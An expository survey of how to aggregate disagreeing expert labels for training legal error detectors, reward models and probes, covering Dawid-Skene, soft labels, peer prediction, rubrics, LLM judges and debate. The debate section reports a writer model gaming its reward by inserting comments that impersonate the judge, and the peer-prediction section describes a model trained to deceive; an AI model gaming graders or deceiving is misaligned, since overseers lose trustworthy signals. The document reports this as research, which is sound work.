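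Dawid-Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with a pool of 12 annotators. When five were experts and seven were mediocre, majority votes of three recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7%. When annotators made more mistakes on one class than on the other, the gap widened, with 79.4% for majority votes and 88.1% for Dawid-Skene, because Dawid-Skene estimates a separate error rate for each class. Every item in a simulation has a true label by design, but some disputed legal questions may not have one.

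### When most annotators share a mistake

Suppose five lawyers label 1,000 sentences. They agree on 800 and are right. On the other 200, the text of a rule conflicts with a line of precedents. Three lawyers follow the precedents and two follow the text, which gives the right answer, as it did for void judgments.

If Dawid-Skene starts from the majority verdicts, it estimates that the three precedent-minded lawyers are right 100% of the time and the two text-minded lawyers 80% of the time. The true figures are the other way round. The next round gives the three lawyers even more weight, so the mistake becomes permanent. More sentences of the same kind would not help, because the wrong answer implies mistakes by only two lawyers instead of three and therefore fits the votes better than the right one.

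The votes do give evidence that the two text-minded lawyers' mistakes are not independent. If they were, and each lawyer was wrong 20% of the time, both would be wrong on the same sentence only about 40 times in 1,000. Instead, they depart from the majority together 200 times and never separately. Medical statisticians have the same problem when two tests for a disease measure the same chemical, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* examines how analysts can detect it.

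Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a rule that assumes judges vote independently can keep making a fixed share of mistakes however many judges the builder adds, even if each judge does better than chance. The rule treats agreement on a shared mistake as strong evidence. In the same setting, a rule that accounts for how the votes depend on each other makes almost no mistakes. The researchers also took the votes of six language models on three real tasks and fitted a model that allows for dependence, which did better than the classical methods.

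But knowing that lawyers vote in blocs does not show which bloc is right. In the example, a model that allows for blocs would find a group of three and a group of two, but we would still need a reason from outside the votes to treat either group's answers as the truth. Dawid-Skene recovers the pattern that best explains which lawyers agree with each other. That pattern is the truth only if the lawyers agree because of the true label, and the votes can cast doubt on this assumption but cannot confirm it.

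Even so, relying on a single trusted expert is not necessarily safer. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence distorted the estimates but still gave much better results than treating one imperfect test as infallible. Letting a senior lawyer overrule everyone else likewise treats one person's verdicts as infallible.

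### Soft labels

Majority voting turns a three-to-two split into the same label as a unanimous verdict. A soft label keeps the difference by recording the share of lawyers who chose each option. If three of five lawyers say "error", the training target is 0.6. A probe can learn from this target without any change to its design, and some reward models can output a distribution too. The usual training loss is:

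loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of lawyers who said "error" and p is the detector's output. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so training pushes the detector to predict what share of lawyers would flag the sentence.

A vote share is the right target if the label stands for professional opinion, but it can be badly misleading if the label stands for what the law is. For the three lawyers in the Dawid-Skene example, the soft label for "error" is 0.33, which is the share of them who saw an error. The model puts the probability of an error at 0.80, provided its assumptions hold. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticizes Dawid-Skene from the other side, for assuming one true label per item and so removing the spread of opinion that soft labels are meant to preserve.

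A soft label also loses who voted which way and why. A five-to-five split over the Sunday contract gives a target of 0.5 whatever caused the split. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) makes a similar complaint about votes in content moderation.

Small panels make poor soft labels. If 80% of the profession would approve a sentence, three randomly chosen lawyers will be unanimous 52% of the time, and the label will show no disagreement. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* measured how many annotators a model needs. With three per item, models got about 81% of the way to their eventual score for matching the spread of votes, but only 51% of the way for identifying which items divide people. With 20 per item, the figures were 94% and 89%. Few builders can afford 20 lawyers per sentence, so they may do better to use large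 panels on a sample of the disputed sentences than to add one more lawyer to every panel.

### Modelling each annotator, and jury learning

To keep track of who said what, a builder can train a separate output for each annotator. *Who Said What* (2017) is an early example of modelling individual labellers. In a probe, all the outputs would use the same activations h, but each lawyer a would have their own weights and constant:

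p_a = σ(w_a · h + b_a)

The detector then predicts what each lawyer would say about a new sentence, including lawyers who are usually in the minority. In the example with two schools, it could predict that three lawyers would approve a sentence and two would reject it, without treating either group as unreliable. But each lawyer must label enough sentences for the detector to learn their habits. The builder also still has to combine the predictions into one verdict, and averaging them has many of the same problems as taking a vote.

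Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) makes that last step an explicit choice. It models every annotator and lets the people who deploy the system decide how much weight each group receives. For the memo detector, one firm might choose a jury of six lawyers who put text first and six who put precedent first, while another might choose a jury that matches the judges in its region. The two juries could give different verdicts on "at any time", and users could see that the difference came from the makeup of the juries.

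This method keeps more information than the others, but it requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to. The builder also needs a good reason for choosing one jury over another. A jury that mirrors the profession would reproduce the consensus of 2025, including its mistake. A jury of textualists would have avoided that mistake, but the builder could not have known this in 2025 without first deciding the legal question.

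### Majority labels and overconfidence

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three of these methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

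The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They averaged the 106 outputs to get the third model's verdict.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | Average confidence when wrong about a hate/offensive dispute |
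|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 64.8% |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

None of the methods closed the gap between unanimous and disputed posts. They differed most clearly in confidence. When the model trained on majority labels got a hate/offensive dispute wrong, it gave an average probability of 71% to a label that at most one of the three annotators had chosen. Its training labels treated two-to-one votes as certain, so they gave it no signal to be less confident on disputed posts. A similarly overconfident detector of legal errors could persuade a lawyer to delete a defensible sentence.

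The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the "correct" answer for a disputed post is decided by a two-to-one vote. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a post offensive and the rest would call it hate speech. Among groups of three that split over the post, 60% have a majority for "offensive". Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly could match the label only 60% of the time, which is close to what the first two models achieved. The low scores therefore do not prove that the models' predictions were poor, or that soft labels failed at their purpose of predicting the split.

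The third model's lower confidence does not show that it recognizes disputed posts in particular, because averaging 106 outputs that differ from each other reduces confidence almost automatically. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can also obscure minority views that the separate outputs had learned. They did not test jury learning because HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

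The researchers argue that the disputes come from different thresholds for hate speech and that builders should fix the annotation scheme, for example by replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm. Their best evidence comes from the words annotators marked to justify their labels. Of the pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had more than half of their marked words in common. Carelessness would not usually produce that much overlap. But with three annotators per post, the researchers could not rule out that some disputes were careless mistakes, and crowdworkers judging offensiveness may behave differently from lawyers judging a rule.

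### The surprisingly popular answer

All the methods so far use only the annotators' verdicts. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to give their own answer and to predict how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through the standard example, which asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of people say yes. They expect almost everyone to agree with them and predict 95% support for "yes". The 20% who know the answer also know that most people get it wrong, so they predict 80%. The average prediction is:

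0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.92

Only 80% say yes, less than the predicted 92%. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

According to MIT, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority across tests that included general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' diagnoses. The inclusion of dermatologists' diagnoses is encouraging for expert labels. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* lists legal disputes among the possible uses, since the method does not need a record of how each person answered other questions.

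The surprisingly popular method could have worked on the void-judgment sentence in 2025. Suppose 90% of lawyers approved the sentence and, never having heard it questioned, predicted that 97% would approve. The other 10% had read the rule closely, knew they were unusual, and predicted 90% approval. The average prediction would have been 96.3% approval and 3.7% "error". Since 10% actually answered "error", it would have been the surprisingly popular answer.

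But the numbers would be the same if the 10% were wrong. If a small group held a mistaken theory that most lawyers had never heard of, and knew that their view was rare, their answer would also be more popular than predicted. The method assumes that people start from the same background beliefs, answer honestly and make unbiased predictions, and that some of them have access to the right answer. It also helps little when a dispute is famous. If lawyers on both sides know that the profession divides 70 to 30, they will all predict that split, and neither answer will be more popular than predicted.

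Results on language models have been poor. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 125 answers per question, 25 from each of five models, on four sets of questions. They tried majority voting, the surprisingly popular answer and three rules that used the models' stated confidence or predictions. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at judging whether an answer was right, and no minority reliably gave the right answer while also predicting the majority's mistake.

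Ai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They prove that, for a limited number of models of different accuracy, a majority vote separates right from wrong answers at least as well on average as the surprisingly popular rule. They suggest that models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects, which is hard to reconcile with the shared mistakes that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found. The proof by Ai and colleagues also assumes that models err independently, though they extend their results to cases where models do not.

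### Peer prediction

Annotators may also have reasons not to say what they think. A lawyer paid by the item might click "no error" every time, and one who expects the builder to reward agreement might guess the popular answer. Peer prediction schemes, which date back at least to work by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005, pay annotators for informative answers when nobody can check them. An answer earns a high score if it helps predict what other people said.

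In one version, the score for lawyer A's answer is:

score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose lawyer B labelled a sentence "error", and a third party thinks there is a 50% chance that B did so. If reading lawyer A's analysis raises that estimate to 80%, A scores log(0.80 / 0.50) = 0.47. If it lowers the estimate to 25%, A scores -0.69. A lawyer who always writes "no error" gives the third party no information and scores zero. A also scores zero for agreeing with B if everyone expected A's answer, because it doesn't change the third party's estimate.

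Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this idea to language models, with a small model as the third party. A classical theorem guarantees that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate, honest answers form an equilibrium, so nobody gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for when beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and third parties and both are representative of the same population.

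In their training experiment, they first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, without using the correct answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 across 85 subjects. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

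Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish an honest copy of a model from one instructed to deceive. The method usually worked better when the third party was much weaker than the models it was scoring. A 360-million-parameter third party scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter third party and 7-billion-parameter participants, the figure was only 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak model cannot solve the problem itself, so it depends more on what it reads, and misleading answers harm its predictions more.

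Two further results matter for disputed fields. First, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy across subjects was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Second, when two or three of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter third party scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. With a much smaller third party, participants were still better off overall if they switched to honesty.

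Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only honesty, and honest people can be wrong. In 2025, the answer of a lawyer who sincerely repeated the maxim about void judgments would have predicted very well what other lawyers thought. Peer prediction could have stopped lawyers from clicking at random or hiding an unpopular view, but it could not have corrected a mistaken belief they shared.

### When a minority can outweigh the majority

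A method can overrule a mistaken majority only if someone gave the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 150 questions from each of three language models. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was among the 16 only 43% of the time. With a yes-or-no label, the right answer is missing only when everyone is wrong, as lawyers might have been about the federal gun law before *Rehaif*.

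The method also needs evidence that distinguishes an informed minority from a mistaken one. Dawid-Skene uses each expert's record on other items, so it can pick out a careful lawyer among careless colleagues. The surprisingly popular answer can pick out a minority that sees a mistake the majority has missed. Peer prediction helps if people would otherwise hide what they know.

A long-running dispute between two schools offers none of these clues. Lawyers on both sides do well on settled sentences, know about the other side and say what they think, so the builder needs evidence from outside the panel, such as the text of the rule or a later ruling. Rulings that settled similar conflicts could show which lawyers had been right before, and Dawid-Skene could use the sentences those rulings settled as known labels instead of starting from the majority. But a lawyer who was right about void judgments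 because the rule's text was clear may be no more reliable than the others when the text is vague.

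## Training reward models on disputed verdicts

The training loss limits how much of the lawyers' disagreement a reward model can keep, however the builder combines their verdicts. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and for each comparison the usual loss uses only the share of annotators who preferred one version to the other.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and a 60–40 split

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores, d = r_A − r_B, into a predicted preference σ(d). Training adjusts the scores to minimize:

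loss = −[q log σ(d) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))]

This is the soft-label loss with σ(d) as the prediction and q as the share of annotators who preferred A. Its slope with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) equals q.

Suppose ten lawyers compare two paragraphs about void judgments. Six prefer the one that says "at any time" and four prefer the one that says "within a reasonable time". The best gap is:

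d = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Two different panels would produce this gap. In one, six lawyers are certain that precedent settles the matter and four are certain that the text does. In the other, all ten are mildly unsure, and each would pick the first paragraph six times out of ten. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. But a small gap is also the right result when two paragraphs differ only by a comma.

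If the builder keeps only the majority label, q becomes 1 and the slope is σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so a larger gap always reduces the loss. The loss falls from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. At a gap of 4, the model predicts that 98% of lawyers will agree about a question that divided them six to four. In practice the gap stays finite because builders stop training at some point and other comparisons also affect the same weights.

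### How reward models treat split comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested what happens on real data. They obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of chatbot responses whose public versions had contained only combined labels. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

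| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
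| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Fabrications and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The researchers themselves agreed moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Length and format could easily influence a lawyer who has to say which of two paragraphs is better, so that question should ask only about accuracy. They should matter less when the lawyer has to say whether a sentence is correct.

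Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on this data, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. After training on MultiPref's majority labels, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.786 when annotators had agreed and 0.798 when they had split. Training on every annotator's label separately, which amounts to using vote shares as soft labels, lowered these figures to 0.669 and 0.663. The model's confidence fell almost as much on the agreed pairs as on the split ones. Soft labels therefore do not guarantee that a reward model will identify new items that divide annotators.

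Language models that compare responses directly behaved similarly. On MultiPref, the judge model picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Such judges can also penalize caution. In another set of real user requests, the researchers found six cases in which one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five of them. A legal assistant that replies "courts disagree about this" could likewise lose to one that gives a confident answer.

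### Scores with a spread

A reward model can instead output two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, to describe how opinions of the response vary. The predicted preference is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability as σ does in the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the mean-and-spread model on MultiPref. It ranked a split pair as more divisive than an agreed pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley-Terry model, slightly worse than chance. It also predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's 1–5 ratings scored 64.8% on that dataset. These are improvements, but a builder who used either model to find disputed sentences would still get many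 of them wrong.

Comparisons alone cannot determine both the mean and the spread. If two paragraphs have means of 2 and 1 and each has a spread of 1, the formula gives Φ(1/1.41) = 0.76. If all four numbers double, it gives Φ(2/2.83), which is also 0.76. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number never changes a predicted preference. The same comparisons may therefore reflect opinions that vary widely about paragraphs of very different quality, or opinions that vary little about paragraphs of similar quality.

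Their solution is to add two yes-or-no questions, called anchors, about each response on its own. For a memo, lawyers could say whether a paragraph is defensible and whether it is safe to send to a client. If "defensible" marks 0 on the scale and "safe" marks 1, the answers determine both numbers:

s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = s × z₁

Here Φ(z₁) is the share of lawyers who call a paragraph defensible, and Φ(z₂) is the share who call it safe. Suppose 84% call a paragraph defensible and 50% call it safe. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both about 1. If only 60% call another paragraph defensible and 50% call it safe, its mean is also 1, but its spread is about 4. With a single score, the two paragraphs would be rated equal, although 16% of lawyers think the first is indefensible and 40% think the second is.

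The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets of divided preferences. But the anchor labels in those experiments came from other reward models or from language-model scores, so it is unclear how well experts' answers would work. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits a range of opinion better than a split between two firm camps. A large spread may mean that lawyers disagree with each other or that each of them wavers, and the builder can tell which only by asking the same lawyers again.

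### When more than one answer is acceptable

Comparisons can also produce a winner when annotators would have accepted both responses. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. A reward model trained to prefer one answer learns to score the other lower.

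In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses separately instead of ranking them. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the responses, so choosing one winner would have discarded a response that most raters found acceptable.

That figure is less striking than it looks because raters accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure shows that people often accept several answers, but the participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers reflect coherent points of view. Chua and colleagues measured only what combining the votes discards and did not train a reward model.

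When training an error detector, it is usually better to ask whether each answer is acceptable than to ask which is best. Under the German examination standard, two opposite solutions can both be defensible. A comparison would teach the reward model to score one of them lower, and a builder might then set the cut-off for "error" between the two scores, so that the detector flags a defensible solution as an error.

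### Splitting a verdict into narrower questions

A builder can also replace the overall verdict with a checklist, or rubric, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the answers. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) does this with LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, and each branch records the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. In one case, a beneficiary sued an insurer, and the claim depended on whether a death was an accident, which depended on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external.

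An answer that predicts the outcome of a case can earn up to ten points, with five for matching the court's final order, up to two for mentioning the issues the court considered, and up to three for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Two groups of licensed lawyers used this scale to grade answers to 44 problems, and the agreement between their scores was 0.87 (Krippendorff's alpha). Strong language models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62–0.74. When the models made mistakes, they were mostly too lenient, because they gave credit for legal concepts that resembled the right one.

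The lawyers' agreement is high partly because the rubric only required them to compare an answer with the court's conclusions, not to judge whether the court was right. The researchers had also removed cases in which the judge had discretion over the result. A rubric of this kind can resolve disputes that come from vague instructions or from graders looking for different things, but graders who use it have to accept the court's view of the law.

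It also moves some disputes into the weights. Suppose a case has four issues. One answer gets the final order right but covers only two issues, both correctly. Another gets the order wrong but covers all four issues and is correct on three:

LEGIT's weights (5, 2, 3): 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5 against 0 + 2 + 2.25 = 4.25

alternative weights (2, 4, 4): 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 against 0 + 4 + 3 = 7

Two lawyers could agree on every item in the checklist and still disagree about which answer is better if they weight the items differently. Lee and colleagues justify their weights by arguing that predicting the order is the purpose of the task, and that reaching the right conclusion on an issue is harder than mentioning it. Those reasons are sensible, but a supervisor training junior lawyers might give more weight to covering the issues.

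Lawyers who disagreed in 2025 about the sentence on void judgments could also have agreed that "at any time" matched the rulings of most appeals courts and conflicted with the wording of the rule. A rubric that scored both points would have left them disputing only how much weight text and precedent deserve. That would still help, because the builder can publish the weights and change them without collecting new labels. A paragraph that reported both the text and the case law could also earn credit for both.

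### Language models in place of experts

Builders often use a language model as the grader because expert time is expensive. They may hope that the model they train will learn what the grader knows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether this happens in 814 training runs. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5.

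Training with graders that had been given the right answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training with a grader that had been given none. A judge's low confidence in a whole category of questions had a much larger effect on new questions. In one experiment, the 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. The model answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the 12 because the researchers had set a strict threshold of 0.98 for the probability that an answer was correct. The judge had given "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

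To check the cause, the researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a grader as lenient overall as the answer key, the refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them all. The overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

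A similar failure in law could be hard to notice. If a judge model rejected a few correct sentences about an unusual topic, such as salvage at sea, a memo-writing model might learn to avoid the topic altogether. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections for each kind of question before training. But their evidence comes from short answers, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in longer writing.

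They also found that a model could be trained without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 agreed. The resulting model scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of one trained on the answer key. The method works only if the model is usually right when its answers agree. Like peer prediction, it cannot correct a shared mistake. A model that had read many opinions repeating "at any time" would probably have repeated the phrase in most of its 32 samples.

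### Should a language model interpret the law?

Some lawyers think language models are already good enough to help with legal interpretation. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, describes the main proposals before arguing against them. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman propose using models to interpret contract terms, because the models have learned from vast amounts of ordinary language and cost less than existing methods. Judge Kevin Newsom asked several models what "physically restrained" means and discussed their answers in a 2024 opinion. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's opinion.

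Grimmelman and colleagues object that the results are unreliable, because small changes to the prompt or settings can reverse an answer. They also object that nobody has shown that the answers measure what a legal text means. They compare this to measuring the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal, which wouldn't work even if the survey were large and perfectly repeatable. They add that a persuasive opinion is not proof of sound legal reasoning, since models can produce persuasive opinions without it.

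A builder can test for unreliability by rewording each question and counting how often the answer changes. Human experts would change some answers too, and newer models may do better than those in the 2024 experiments. The other objection is harder to answer for a disputed question, because no accepted result exists to compare with the model's. Part of that objection concerns the legitimacy of court decisions, which matters less when a model only labels training data, but the builder still needs some reason to think the labels are right. A language model's verdict is easier to defend on narrow questions, such as whether a paragraph mentions a deadline, than on the legal conclusion.

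### Why optimization makes label errors matter more

A passive detector meets its own blind spots only as often as they occur in the memos it reads. If a reward model's scores help choose or train the writer's output, the writer will produce more of whatever the model overrates. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a particular false statement that appears in 1% of drafts. A detector reading drafts at random would make this mistake 1% of the time. If a system writes 64 independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a false one is:

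1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that training against a reward model amplifies its errors. A good fit to the existing labels is therefore not enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model must also stay reliable on the outputs that optimization leads to, which may be unlike anything the annotators saw.

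In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how easily ordinary tests miss the damage from wrong labels. Wu trained reward models on a dataset after swapping the winner and loser in some of its comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of comparisons that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Experts tend to disagree about close calls, so disputed items may influence a reward model far out of proportion to their number.

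Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, the chosen responses were no better than random ones. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so this evaluation would miss any mistakes in those labels.

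In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 online annotators why they had chosen a response, after secretly swapping it for the one they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some defended the rejected response in detail. Lawyers who have studied a question may be harder to fool, but the result suggests that written reasons may not reliably show builders why experts disagree.

Some scoring errors are harmless, and some can help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified model, that an error has little effect if the writer almost never produces the output being scored. Underrating a mediocre output can help, because training may otherwise settle on it and take a very long time to find a better one. Accuracy at ranking responses treats all errors alike, and in their experiments it was often a poor predictor of how well a language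 model performed after training. Measures that accounted for an error's likely harm usually did better, though their predictions could still be weak. A builder should therefore look for scoring errors on paragraphs the memo writer actually produces.

Training a model to maximize even a carefully designed score can make its output less complete. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its score on the LEGIT rubrics, it got more orders and issues right but mentioned fewer issues. They suggest that it learned to leave out the subtle ones. A lawyer who wanted a complete list of risks could find the trained model's memos worse, despite their higher scores.

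Another approach is to tell the writer model whose feedback it is receiving. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its editorial perspective. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without the labels. The original model scored 82% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. In law, similar labels could keep text-first and precedent-first verdicts separate instead of merging them into one score.

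### Debate as a source of reward

Debate is meant to make a weak judge harder to exploit. One model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Gemini model to write and to criticize answers to competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. If the writer earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. The training rewards never used the correct answers, which served only to measure the results.

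Without a critic, the writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this or something similar almost every time. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The writer's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which is more useful because someone without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

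In early trials of debate, critics won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. The limit also restricts how fully a critic can explain a subtle mistake, which could be a serious problem in law.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's verdicts without training a writer on them. On programming and logic puzzles, debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

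In those three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the writer that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. The experiment with former capitals suggests an exception when wrongful rejections fall on one kind of question and the writer can decline to answer, because the writer may then stop answering all questions of that kind.

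All of these results come from tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective fields. In 2025, a critic could have pointed the judge to the rule by quoting the words "within a reasonable time". The writer could have replied by citing the decisions of eleven appeals courts, and the judge would still have had to decide which mattered more. Debate can make the judge notice a neglected argument, but it does not provide a standard for weighing it. A builder also cannot confirm that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors in disputed sentences, because that test requires known answers too.

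## Training probes on disputed verdicts

A reward model has to learn from somebody's verdicts, but a probe might not need verdicts on disputed sentences. The language model whose activations it reads has already processed a vast amount of legal text and may represent whether a sentence is correct before any lawyer labels it. If a builder could find that representation without verdicts on the disputed sentences, nobody would have to settle a question that divides the profession. This is appealing for void judgments, because almost any panel of lawyers in 2025 would have taught the probe the wrong answer.

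There are three main ways to fit a probe, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Route | Labels the builder needs | What must hold for the probe to track correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Expert verdicts on disputed sentences | The verdicts are mostly right, and the mistakes follow no pattern |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | Verdicts on settled questions only | The model represents correctness in the same way for settled and disputed questions |
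| Unsupervised elicitation | None for training, though a few help to show which output means "true" | Correctness is the most prominent pattern that passes a consistency test |

### Fitting a probe to expert labels

Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the two groups of training examples. Marks and Tegmark point out that these weights may not match the direction in which the model represents truth. If the activations also vary with something else, such as writing style, logistic regression may tilt its weights to cancel that variation. Their alternative is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

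θ = μ_true − μ_false, and p = σ(θ · h)

Here p is the estimated probability that a statement is true. In their tests, this probe was about as accurate as logistic regression. Shifting a model's activations along θ also did more to make the model treat false statements as true than shifting them along the logistic regression direction, which suggests that θ is closer to the direction the model uses.

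The formula also shows how bad labels affect a probe. If there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences and lawyers mislabel 20% of each at random, the difference between the averages shrinks to 60% of its former length but still points the same way. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because they change the direction of the difference.

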